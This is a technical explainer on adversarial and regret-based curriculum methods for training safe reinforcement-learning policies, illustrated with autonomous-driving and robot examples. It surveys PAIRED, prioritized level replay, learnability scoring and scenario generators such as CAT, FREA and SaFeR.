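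All of that is true, but a mix can be uncertain without being completely unknown. Suppose that 1,000 recorded trips contain 19 cut-ins, a share of 1.9% with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. That estimate is too imprecise to establish whether the assertive policy is feasible, since that policy needs a share below 1.4%. But it's extremely unlikely that the share was above 7% when the trips were recorded, and only a share that high would justify the timid policy. Rarer classes are much harder to measure. If a kind of accident occurs in 0.1% of trips, estimating its share to within 10% takes around 100,000 trips, and the share may have changed before anyone has recorded that many.

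## The case for training where regret or learnability is highest

An adversary that minimises the policy's score gravitates to scenarios that no policy can solve, such as the unavoidable collisions in the driving example. An adversary that maximises regret would leave them alone. Regret is the gap, in one scenario, between the best achievable score and the policy's score:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,x) = \max_{\pi'} V_r^{\pi'}(x) - V_r^{\pi}(x).$$

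Regret is zero when no policy can avoid the crash, because the best achievable score is then as low as that of the policy being trained. It is also zero when that policy already does as well as possible. To raise regret, the adversary must therefore find scenarios in which some other policy would do better.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) connects this idea with the older theory of decisions under ignorance, which covers choices where nobody can assign probabilities to the circumstances. Random sampling of scenarios corresponds to Laplace's rule of treating all cases as equally likely, and worst-case training corresponds to Wald's maximin rule. Training on regret corresponds to Savage's minimax regret rule, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

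They also prove that minimax regret, unlike the other two rules, is guaranteed to select a policy that succeeds in every solvable scenario, provided such a policy exists. No one has to label which scenarios are solvable. The proof also assumes that every episode ends in success or failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of scores within either group. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible then has a regret smaller than the gap in every scenario, solvable or not. A policy that fails in even one solvable scenario has a regret at least as large as the gap there, so it cannot minimize the maximum regret.

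### Reward regret for the three policies

Among the three invented driving policies, the best reward is 1.00 in routine driving, 0.80 in cut-ins and 0 in unavoidable collisions. A policy's regret in each type of scenario is the best reward minus its own.

| Policy | Routine | Aggressive cut-in | Unavoidable collision | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Balanced | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
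| Timid | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 |

Minimax regret selects the balanced policy without using any traffic statistics, and that policy is also the best of the three under the budget on the deployment mix.

The timid policy has the largest regret in routine driving, so a regret adversary would train it on ordinary traffic until it stopped driving too slowly. Even with the unavoidable class removed, an adversary that minimises reward would choose cut-ins, where the timid policy earns 0.55, over routine driving, where it earns 0.60. Training on regret therefore discourages over-conservatism, which no purely worst-case objective is designed to do.

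The balanced policy is chosen partly because the scoring uses reward instead of cost. Without the unavoidable class, the lowest rewards of the assertive, balanced and timid policies are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.55, so worst-case training on reward would also pick the balanced policy. The worst-case limit on cost led to the timid policy.

A bound on regret that holds in each scenario also holds on average over any mix of scenarios, by the same averaging argument as for worst-case cost. The balanced policy therefore earns on average at most 0.03 less than a driver who could use the best of the three policies in each scenario.

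### PAIRED: a second policy as the yardstick

Outside toy examples, nobody knows the best achievable score, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learning policy. Their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three networks: a teacher that builds environments, a protagonist (the policy the designers want) and an antagonist for comparison. Each round of training has four steps.

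1. The teacher sets the free parameters of an environment, such as the walls, the start and the goal of a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the teacher and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

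In an unsolvable maze, neither policy reaches the goal, so the regret estimate is zero and the teacher gets no reward. If the policies' reward includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist's return is highest in easy mazes, so the regret estimate is highest in the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the teacher is rewarded only for harder ones, which produces a curriculum of increasing difficulty.

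Dennis and colleagues found that estimating regret from one policy's maximum return and the other's mean return makes the training signal less noisy. But if chance affects the outcome, two identical policies will show positive regret, because the best of several episodes usually beats the average. In traffic with unpredictable drivers, the teacher could earn reward from randomness alone.

In the theoretical argument, the teacher and the antagonist act as a single player that chooses both an environment and a comparison policy. Whatever this player gains, the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum and the minimax theorem applies. At a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, the protagonist's policy minimises the largest regret that any choice of environment and comparison policy could produce.

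The proof assumes that the teacher and the antagonist jointly play a best response. Without that coordination, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

The policies were tested on hand-designed mazes they had not seen before. Those trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for worst-case training and 0% for random sampling. On another difficult maze, PAIRED policies succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each figure comes from five training runs with ten trials each, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

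A second experiment used a simulated hopping robot and an adversary that applies torques to its joints. Dennis and colleagues raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's strength to the robot's full strength over 300 training iterations, then removed the limit. The worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible without the hand-tuned maximum force that Pinto and colleagues had needed.

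PAIRED was less reliable in later work. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a car-racing simulator in which the teacher draws the track. The teacher found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist drove badly even on those. The tracks became less complex as training went on, the opposite of the intended curriculum. The equilibrium theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes only the outcome if training reaches an equilibrium.

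### Prioritized level replay

Jiang and colleagues proposed prioritized level replay, a simpler approach that needs neither a learned teacher nor an antagonist. It generates random environments, called levels, scores them after the policy has tried them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. Each training episode either replays a level from the buffer or tries a new random one.

The original algorithm also trained on the new random levels, and Jiang and colleagues showed that this weakens the guarantee. If returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$ and a share $u$ of the training episodes comes from the random generator, the policy's largest regret at equilibrium is at most $2(B^+-B^-)\,u$ above the smallest possible value. When half the episodes are random, this margin equals the whole range of returns, so the bound guarantees nothing.

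Their robust version uses random levels only for scoring and updates the policy only on replayed levels, so $u$ is zero. On 20 replicas of Formula One tracks, it beat the original algorithm by a statistically significant margin with half as many gradient updates. Both versions also beat PAIRED on the mazes.

The guarantee assumes a buffer ranked by true regret. In practice the algorithm ranks levels by one of two estimates, both of which use the policy's value function $V(o_t)$, a learned prediction of future reward from the observation $o_t$. Positive value loss (PVL) starts from the prediction error at each step, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)$, and computes

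$$\mathrm{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\!\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}})^{k-t}\,\delta_k,\;0\right),$$

where $T$ is the episode length and $\lambda_{\mathrm{GAE}}$ is a smoothing constant unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. The inner sum measures how much better than predicted the rest of the episode went, and the maximum discards the disappointments. The other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), compares the predictions with the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the policy has ever achieved on the level:

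$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big).$$

Neither formula uses the best achievable score. PVL takes its target from the current policy, which may be poor, and MaxMC uses $R_{\max}$, the highest return the policy has achieved on the level so far. If the policy has never solved a level, $R_{\max}$ is low and so is the regret estimate, even if another policy would solve the level easily.

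For several years these two estimates were the standard way to apply regret. ACCEL, a successor that produces harder levels by making small random changes to high-scoring ones, also relied on these estimates. Researchers began to replace them because someone checked what they measured.

### What the estimates tracked

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, ran the check on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using laser range readings. They took the best policy trained using prioritized replay with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. They compared each level's score with the policy's success rate on that level.

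MaxMC did not correlate with how much the policy could still learn from a level, and it correlated slightly with the policy's success rate. PVL was somewhat better, but so noisy that it often ranked levels the policy had already mastered alongside the useful ones. As a result, a method meant to find the policy's weaknesses spent much of its training on levels the policy could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because it has to predict the outcome from a very limited view of the surroundings.

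Their replacement is a direct measure called learnability. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a level (in this formula only, not the deployment mix), then

$$\text{learnability} = p\,(1-p).$$

Learnability is the policy's success rate on a level multiplied by its failure rate. The success rate is the chance that the policy will experience a success it can learn from, and the failure rate is the room for improvement. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time, and it is zero for levels that the policy always or never solves. Calculating it requires no optimal policy or value function.

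The Sampling for Learnability algorithm runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores. It then trains the policy for 50 updates, drawing half of each batch from these levels and half from new random ones, before collecting a new set.

To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 random solvable levels and found the worst few per cent for each trained policy. They then ran the policy on those levels again, so that bad luck in the first run would not lower its score. In the single-robot task, Sampling for Learnability had the highest success rates on these levels, ahead of random sampling, prioritized replay and ACCEL, but the methods were about equal when averaged over all 10,000 levels. A cost budget limits average cost, so a gain confined to the worst levels would help a policy meet its budget only if those levels account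 for much of its cost.

They also trained a policy on solvable levels only, ranked by failure rate, which is close to true regret on such levels. This policy did about as well as the one trained with the learnability method. Ranking by failure rate did badly when they included unsolvable levels, because those have a failure rate of 100% and so rank highest. True regret therefore works as a training signal, and the problem was in how it was estimated.

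Learnability and regret can favor different scenarios, as the driving policies show. If an episode without a collision counts as a success, the timid policy's learnability is about 0.02 in cut-ins and 0.001 in routine driving. A learnability teacher would therefore give it more cut-ins, while a regret teacher would give it routine traffic. The timid policy's main fault is driving too slowly, which a score based only on collisions does not measure. A designer could also require the car to arrive on time for an episode to count as a success, but would then have to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

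Rutherford and colleagues restrict their claims to deterministic tasks with a binary outcome. For continuous rewards, they suggest scoring levels by the variance of returns over repeated attempts at the same level, but they did not test this. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted the learnability score because PVL and MaxMC performed poorly.

### New estimates and generators in 2026

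*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, from January 2026, returns to regret with a different estimate. It reverses the logic of PVL. A difficult level tends to go worse than the policy predicted, so the new estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), looks for disappointments. Call the policy's prospect $m$ steps after state $s_t$

$$W_m = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\gamma^{j}\, r_{t+j} + \gamma^{m}\, V(s_{t+m}),$$

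which is the reward it has collected since $s_t$ plus the value it predicts from there on. For a stretch of $n$ steps, the estimate is the best prospect along the way minus the prospect at the end:

$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0\le m\le n} W_m - W_n .$$

Suppose an agent in a maze starts with a predicted value of 0.5, reaches a corridor where the prediction is 0.8, and finishes in a dead end where it is 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the estimate is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the environment is deterministic and the value function is accurate, a policy that took the same route to the corridor could earn 0.8 from there, so the best achievable score is at least 0.8. The full score averages these gaps over different values of $n$ and over the whole episode.

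An overoptimistic value function would give high scores to impossible levels, so the method sets the score to zero for any level that the policy has never solved. Like learnability, this rule gives an unavoidable hazard the same score as one that a better driver could avoid but the current policy never has.

The paper also brings back the learned teacher in a form called DEGen. PAIRED's teacher builds a whole level and then receives a single reward, which makes it hard to tell which wall mattered. DEGen's teacher fills in each part of the maze only when that part comes into the student's view, and receives a reward for each part. The test mazes required the student to fetch a key and unlock a door, which few random mazes require. The table gives the average share of hand-designed test mazes solved, over eight training runs.

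| Training method | Plain mazes | Key mazes, 13×13 training | Key mazes, 17×17 training | Key mazes, 21×21 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.76 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Prioritized replay, PVL | 0.75 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Prioritized replay, MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | – | – |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | – | – |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Prioritized replay, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
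| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

On the key mazes, prioritized replay scored 0.03 and 0.29 with the two old estimates, much worse than no curriculum. Changing only the estimate raised its score to 0.84. The learned teacher made little difference in small mazes, tied with prioritized replay at 17×17, and outperformed it at 21×21, where random generation seldom produces a maze that needs the key.

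These comparisons hold the number of policy updates fixed. But DEGen took about 26 hours per run on the key mazes, compared with about 7 for prioritized replay, so part of DEGen's advantage comes from extra computation.

The ranking also changed on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares and most random levels are impossible to solve. ACCEL with MaxMC did best, with DEGen close behind, and both replay methods did worse with MNA than with MaxMC. Sampling for Learnability solved only 2 of the 20 test puzzles, and those only some of the time. No single estimate has worked best in every environment, which matters for driving because nobody knows in advance which of these environments traffic resembles.

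*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, August 2026) puts more weight on the order of scenarios. Its method, PATH, requires the designer to specify which scenarios are harder versions of which others. PATH begins with many random routes from easy scenarios to hard ones, and moves along a route only when the policy's return passes a threshold. A second phase then concentrates on scenarios with high estimated regret, still using PVL as the estimate.

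After 20,000 updates, PATH solved 99.4% of 1,000 random mazes, compared with 97.7% for prioritized replay, 97.6% for ACCEL and 95.0% for random sampling. When the task was to walk a two-legged robot over rough ground, PATH solved 11% of 1,000 random terrains and ACCEL solved 4%. Most of those terrains were too hard for any of the trained policies, so the low percentages partly reflect the test set.

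PATH never left its random phase on the maze task, so the ordering of the scenarios, not regret, produced the whole gain there. On the walking task, PATH left the random phase after about 8,000 updates and kept improving, while a version that stayed in that phase stopped improving. Regret seems to help once broad practice has covered most of what the policy can learn. Traffic offers natural orderings, since a cut-in gets harder as the gap shrinks, but combining several orderings takes judgement.

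### Regret that training cannot remove

Even an exact regret score can direct training to environments where the agent cannot improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end in one and at the right end in the other. The reward is 1 for finding the goal and −1 for missing it. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1.0 in both mazes and training cannot lower it.

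If there are also ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, regret on those mazes can never exceed 0.9. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore train the agent only on the two T-mazes, half the time each. The agent may perform very poorly on ordinary mazes and still satisfy minimax regret, because its largest regret is 1.0 whether or not it learns them. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

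Scoring by learnability does not avoid the problem in this case, because an agent that guesses at random succeeds half the time, which gives the T-mazes the highest possible learnability.

Traffic is full of such pairs. A driver in the next lane drifts towards the line and then either cuts in or drifts back. Early braking is right if the driver cuts in and wasteful otherwise, but the policy has to choose before its observations distinguish the two cases. Regret compares it with the best policy for that one scenario, which in effect has advance information about what the driver will do. If these ambiguous moments have the highest regret, the teacher will keep selecting them and neglect all other scenarios, including ordinary driving where the policy could still improve.

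Beukman and colleagues propose solving the problem in stages with an algorithm called ReMiDi. The first stage finds a minimax-regret policy and records which levels its teacher samples. The second stage freezes the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations that can occur in those levels, and a new teacher looks for the highest regret among the remaining levels. Training can then change only what the policy does after it has seen something that rules out the earlier levels. The process repeats until the stages have covered every level.

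Each stage of ReMiDi provably leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret among the rest. In the paper's experiments with high irreducible regret, ordinary regret training stagnated while ReMiDi continued to learn. The paper presents ReMiDi as a proof of concept, and each stage must reach equilibrium before the next begins.

For a driving policy, the drawback of this freezing is that the first-stage behaviour also applies to any routine traffic that begins in the same way as an ambiguous cut-in, however rare real cut-ins are. ReMiDi repairs neglected skills in situations the policy can recognise as different. It doesn't weight the ambiguous cases by how often each outcome happens, which would require knowing the deployment mix.

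### Bounded loss of reward, unbounded cost

All these methods compute regret from reward, so a low maximum regret does not limit safety cost unless the reward already includes it. In the driving example, the assertive policy has a regret of 0.30 because its reward drops to 0.50 in cut-ins. If the designers had recorded collisions only as cost and its reward in cut-ins were 0.78, its largest regret would be 0.02. The policy would then be preferred to the balanced one under minimax regret, even though its average cost would still be over the budget.

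Regret is measured against a comparison policy that has no cost budget. In some scenarios, that policy may get the best score by taking risks the budget forbids, which leaves a policy that stays within budget with regret it cannot remove. A teacher that selects for high regret will keep choosing these scenarios and push the policy towards risky behaviour. One possible fix is to include cost in the regret, though this changes which scenarios the teacher selects.

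A regret teacher also shifts the training mix. If random choices among the three driving policies are allowed, the teacher's equilibrium strategy is to send a cut-in in one episode out of eleven and routine driving in the rest. At that mix, the assertive and balanced policies have the same average regret, about 0.027, and the timid policy's is far higher. If a Lagrangian algorithm applied the budget of 0.01 to these episodes, the balanced policy would slightly exceed it, with an average cost of (10 × 0.002 + 0.10)/11 ≈ 0.0109. The multiplier would then rise and make the policy a little more cautious than the budget requires, even though its cost on the deployment mix is less than half the budget. Regret alone therefore does not solve the problem of applying $d$ to the wrong mix.

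All of this assumes that training reaches the equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues state that their theorems do not guarantee convergence, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states the minimax-regret result with the same condition. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes why this condition is hard to meet. The curriculum determines the experience that changes the student, and the student's behaviour determines the next curriculum. A Lagrange multiplier would add a third quantity that changes with the other two. The experiments with PAIRED, prioritized replay, learnability, DEGen and PATH measured returns and success rates but set no cost budget, so none of them had a multiplier.

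## The case for restricting the adversary to plausible and solvable scenarios

A regret teacher gets no reward for a crash that no policy could avoid, but its objective doesn't require other drivers to behave realistically. It could fill a training run with cars that reverse through junctions, and a policy that learned to brake for them would earn less reward on real roads, where almost nobody drives that way. Many driving researchers therefore restrict the adversary directly, allowing it to attack the current policy only with behaviour that is likely given recorded traffic and that leaves the policy a way to avoid a crash.

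Restricting the adversary to plausible and solvable scenarios removes two causes of needless caution in a policy with a cost budget. In implausible scenarios, the policy learns to defend against dangers that add almost nothing to its average cost in use. Unsolvable scenarios add a cost that no policy can reduce, so the Lagrange multiplier rises without making the policy any safer.

### Possible, likely and solvable

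In a CMDP, a feasible policy is one that meets its budget. Researchers also use "feasible" for three different requirements on scenarios. A scenario is physically possible if real vehicles could carry out the motions in it, which rules out a car that jumps a full lane sideways in a tenth of a second. It is likely under real data if a model of recorded traffic gives it a reasonable probability. It is solvable if at least one policy could avoid the safety failure.

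Likely behaviour is nearly always possible, because real vehicles produced the recordings, but the requirements are otherwise independent. Reversing back across a junction to block another car is possible and usually easy for that car to avoid, but very unlikely. Drivers on real roads sometimes run a red light when the crossing car is three metres away, and no policy can prevent that crash.

### CAT: recorded scenes altered to cause collisions

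Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, worked out a pattern that later methods still follow. CAT, short for closed-loop adversarial training, uses the max-min objective of worst-case training but limits the adversary to a set $\mathcal{F}$ of traffic behaviours that match real driving:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \; J_R(\pi,f).$$

The reward is the car's progress towards its destination minus a fixed penalty for a collision. Zhang and colleagues call $\mathcal{F}$ the feasible set, meaning the set of realistic traffic scenes, which may include unsolvable ones.

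To search this set, they ask which behaviour of another vehicle is most probable given that a crash happens. Let $X$ be the map and the first second of a recorded scene, $Y^{\text{op}}$ the other vehicle's future path, and $Y^{\text{ego}}$ the path of the car that the policy drives. If the policy's car reacts to the other vehicle and not the other way round, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(Y^{\text{ego}},Y^{\text{op}}\mid \text{crash},X)\;\propto\; P(Y^{\text{op}}\mid X)\;P(Y^{\text{ego}}\mid Y^{\text{op}},X)\;P(\text{crash}\mid Y^{\text{ego}},Y^{\text{op}}).$$

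The three factors are the probability that a real driver would take the path $Y^{\text{op}}$, the probability that the policy's car would respond with $Y^{\text{ego}}$, and the probability that the two paths collide. Predicting the driver's path is a standard problem, and trained models for it already exist. CAT combines the factors as follows.

1. A motion model called DenseTNT proposes 32 paths for one other vehicle over the next eight seconds and gives each a probability.
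2. The algorithm retrieves the policy's last five drives through the same scene.
3. It checks every pair of paths for a collision. A pair that first collides at time step $k$ gets the weight $0.99^k$, because predictions become less certain further ahead. A pair that never collides gets zero.
4. For each proposed path, it adds up these weights over the five drives, counting more probable drives more heavily, and multiplies the sum by the path's own probability. The path with the highest result becomes the attack.
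5. The policy drives through the altered scene, learns from it, and adds the new drive to the store.

This procedure ranks colliding paths by probability but sets no minimum, so it can select an implausible one. If only one of the 32 proposals hits the car, CAT will choose it even if the motion model gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance, because every other proposal scores zero. The formula also requires the car's response to the proposed path, but the stored drives don't respond to it, so CAT aims at where the car has recently driven. The procedure doesn't check whether the car could avoid the collision.

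CAT's main practical advantage is speed. It generates an attack in about 3.3 seconds, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE, an earlier generator with a similar success rate, so it can keep producing new attacks throughout training.

Zhang and colleagues took 500 scenes with complex interactions from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. They tested each policy on the recorded traffic and then on attacks that CAT generated against that policy.

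| Training traffic | Route completed, recorded | Crashes, recorded | Route completed, attacked | Crashes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 72.91% | 19.89% | 63.48% | 43.33% |
| Rule-based attacks | 62.42% | 15.61% | 56.68% | 30.31% |
| Attacks generated before training | 68.89% | 17.15% | 63.48% | 36.96% |
| CAT | 72.47% | 13.43% | 67.62% | 28.15% |

CAT reduced crashes in recorded traffic by about a third and left route completion almost unchanged. Hand-written attack rules also reduced crashes, but the policy completed ten percentage points less of its route, which Zhang and colleagues describe as over-conservative. Among the results on plausible attacks, this comparison supports the restriction most directly, because the same learning algorithm became timid with crude attacks and not with realistic ones. (Two rows have the same route completion under attack, down to the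 error margin of 1.46 points, so one of them may be a copying error.)

The experiment had no cost budget. The collision penalty was fixed, like a Lagrange multiplier that is never updated, and the 13% crash rate is far above any plausible limit. The table shows a better trade-off between progress and crashes, but it doesn't show whether a policy trained with a budget would have reached the right balance between them.

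### Attack strength minus implausibility

A single formula covers the idea of an attack with an anchor in real data. Let $p_0$ be the data model, a distribution over scenarios learned from recordings, and let $A_\pi(x)$ be the attack score of scenario $x$, such as the current policy's expected cost there. The adversary picks the training mix $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[A_\pi(x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_0(x)} .$$

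The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $q$ equals $p_0$ and grows as $q$ shifts towards scenarios that the data model considers rare. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of that shift. The best mix for the adversary is

$$q(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{A_\pi(x)/\beta}.$$

Chung, Lee and colleagues derived this solution for regret in *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*. Their teacher maximises regret plus $1/\omega$ times the entropy of the mix, and the entropy term rewards variety. The solution is proportional to $u(x)\,e^{\omega\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,x)}$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution. This is the formula above with $u$ as the anchor and $\beta = 1/\omega$.

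Chung and colleagues generate environments with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample through many small corrections. They train it once on randomly generated environments and then leave it fixed. A second network predicts the distribution of the policy's returns in an environment. They estimate regret as the average of the best returns in this distribution minus the average of all of them. At each correction, the gradient of this estimate pushes the sample towards higher regret, while the diffusion model pulls it back towards environments like those in its training set.

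Policies trained with this method generalised better to unseen mazes and rough terrain than those trained with earlier teachers. However, the method's anchor is a random generator, which keeps the environments varied but does not make them realistic. To produce realistic environments, the diffusion model would have to learn from recordings of the places where the policy will work.

The three invented classes of driving scenario show the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the data model matches the deployment mix and the adversary attacks the assertive policy, using expected cost as the attack score.

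| $\beta$ | Routine | Aggressive cut-in | Unavoidable collision | Cut-ins if the adversary may use only solvable scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 72.3% | 16.9% | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.9% | 10.9% | 85.2% | 73.8% |
| 0.05 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

If $\beta$ is too large, the adversary barely changes the mix of scenarios, and cut-ins remain almost as rare in training as on the road. If $\beta$ is too small, the data model has little effect and the adversary behaves like the worst-case one. At $\beta=0.1$, unavoidable collisions already make up 85% of episodes, although the data model assigns them a probability of only 0.1%. Plausibility alone doesn't exclude them because they have the highest attack score, which is the argument for a separate solvability requirement.

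With only solvable scenarios, a moderate $\beta$ works well in this example. At $\beta=0.2$, the assertive policy faces a cut-in in 19% of episodes, ten times the natural rate. Once training has produced the balanced policy, cut-ins have a lower attack score and fall to 3.1% of episodes. The balanced policy's average cost on that mix is about 0.005, within the budget of 0.01. At $\beta=0.05$, however, the balanced policy would face a cut-in in 12% of episodes and its average cost would be 0.014, so only the timid policy would stay within the budget. The balanced policy goes over budget when $\beta$ falls below about 0.064, a threshold that can't be determined from the budget alone.

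### The same anchor for a robot

In robotics, the data model often describes the simulator's parameters. Engineers record the real robot's motion and look for values of mass, friction and motor delay that make the simulator reproduce the recordings. Usually many combinations fit, so the result is a range or a distribution. An adversary that stays close to this range or distribution can't give the robot a floor whose friction is inconsistent with the recordings. Pinto and colleagues also limited their adversary by capping its force, but they set the cap by hand, without such data.

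Suppose the friction coefficient estimated from the recordings is normally distributed with mean 0.80 and standard deviation 0.05, and the policy's expected cost rises by 0.02 for every 0.01 that friction falls. Under the formula for $q$, friction is still normally distributed with the same standard deviation, but its mean falls by $2\times0.05^2/\beta = 0.005/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the average friction in training is 0.795, so the adversary has almost no effect. With $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.75, one standard deviation below the estimate. With $\beta=0.01$ it is 0.30, which makes the floor far more slippery than anything in the data.

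The shift also depends on the variance of the estimate. If fewer test runs had left a standard deviation of 0.10, the shift at $\beta=0.1$ would be 0.20 instead of 0.05. An anchored adversary therefore shifts poorly measured parameters the most. This is reasonable protection against ignorance, but a few more test runs would remove some of the resulting caution.

### FREA: learning where an escape exists

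*FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) requires scenarios to be solvable, which CAT does not. Its adversary controls nearby vehicles and must keep the policy's car inside its largest feasible region, the set of states from which some policy could still avoid a collision.

They define the region with a function $h(s)$ that equals −1 when every other vehicle is more than 10 cm away and 18 otherwise. The value of a state is the worst $h$ that the best possible driver would meet from there on:

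$$V_h^*(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s .$$

If $V_h^*(s)\le 0$, an escape exists. If it is positive, no driver could avoid the collision.

Nobody can compute this minimum over all policies, so Chen and colleagues estimate it from 300,000 recorded interactions in the CARLA driving simulator. Two scripted or trained drivers supplied 100,000 each in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied another 100,000 against an unrestricted adversary. The training loss weights overestimates of the state value nine times as heavily as underestimates, which pulls the estimate towards the outcome of the best action in the data. The method can therefore detect an escape only if the recorded drivers took similar actions in similar states.

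The adversary's reward comes from reaching a point on the car's planned route, which creates conflicts without directly rewarding a crash. While the car is inside the region at the current and next step, the adversary maximises this reward. Otherwise it tries to restore the car's escape. (As printed, the formula adds the violation term with a plus sign, which would make violations worse. The description implies a minus.)

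In one simulated town, a capable test driver collided in 37.5% of runs against the unrestricted adversary and 5.0% of runs against FREA. In a second town, the rates were 30.0% and 5.7%. Since the driver avoided a collision in about 95% of the FREA runs, few of those scenes can have been unsolvable. Chen and colleagues also report an infeasible ratio, which fell from 35.6% to 31.1% in the first town and from 51.2% to 27.2% in the second. This ratio is the share of unsolvable states along paths that ended in a collision, not the share of unsolvable scenes.

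FREA has no model of human driving, and its evaluation includes no measure of realism. Chen and colleagues measure near misses, using the time to collision and the time between two vehicles passing through the same point, and find more of them in FREA's scenarios than in ordinary traffic. FREA's failure cases include a vehicle that reverses to attack again, one that crosses a solid yellow line, and one that mounts the pavement. Such attacks can be escapable but very unlikely on a real road.

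Chen and colleagues also trained new driving policies against different traffic. The table gives their collision rates, averaged over ten runs.

| Trained against | Ordinary traffic, Town05 | Ordinary traffic, Town02 | FREA traffic, Town05 | FREA traffic, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 11% | 39% | 39% | 79% |
| Unrestricted adversary | 17% | 40% | 36% | 79% |
| FREA | 3% | 40% | 31% | 73% |

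In Town05, the unrestricted adversary made the policy worse in ordinary traffic and FREA made it better, as expected from the argument for solvability. With FREA, the policy was safer and left less of its routes unfinished, but the average time for a completed route rose from 68 to 75 seconds. In Town02, neither adversary helped in ordinary traffic. A benefit in one of two towns is encouraging but only weakly supports a general claim.

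### SaFeR: likely moves that leave an escape

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, March 2026) combines a model of human driving with a solvability check. The driving model works like a language model, except that each token is a combination of acceleration and turning rate. With 63 values of each, the vocabulary has 3,969 tokens. At each decision, the model gives every token a probability based on the map and the vehicles' recent movements.

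The adversary keeps only the 20 most probable tokens. For each one, it computes where the attacking vehicle would be next and applies a value function $V_h$ that Cui and colleagues learned in the same way as FREA's. If the policy's car could still escape, the token's score is the distance between the vehicles. Otherwise, the score is $V_h$ plus 50. The adversary takes the token with the lowest score, so adding 50 makes it prefer any solvable option to any unsolvable one.

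Cui and colleagues used 1,000 scenes each from Waymo and nuPlan, two datasets of recorded driving. To measure the strength of the attack, they first let the car follow its recorded path and counted collisions. Then they put a reactive planner in control and counted how often it got through the scene, which they call the solution rate. To measure realism, they compared the distributions of the attacker's velocities and accelerations with the recorded ones, using a divergence that is zero when two distributions match.

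On the Waymo scenes, SaFeR caused collisions with the recorded path in 76.1% of cases and had a solution rate of 86.5%. On nuPlan, the collision rate was 75.7% and the solution rate was 80.1%. At most 13.5% of the Waymo scenes and 19.9% of the nuPlan scenes were therefore unsolvable. The true shares are probably lower, because the planner may have failed in scenes that a better driver would have solved. In the same comparison on Waymo, FREA had a solution rate of 71.9%. Adv-BMT, which builds scenes backwards from a collision, had the strongest attacks but a solution rate of only 32.4%.

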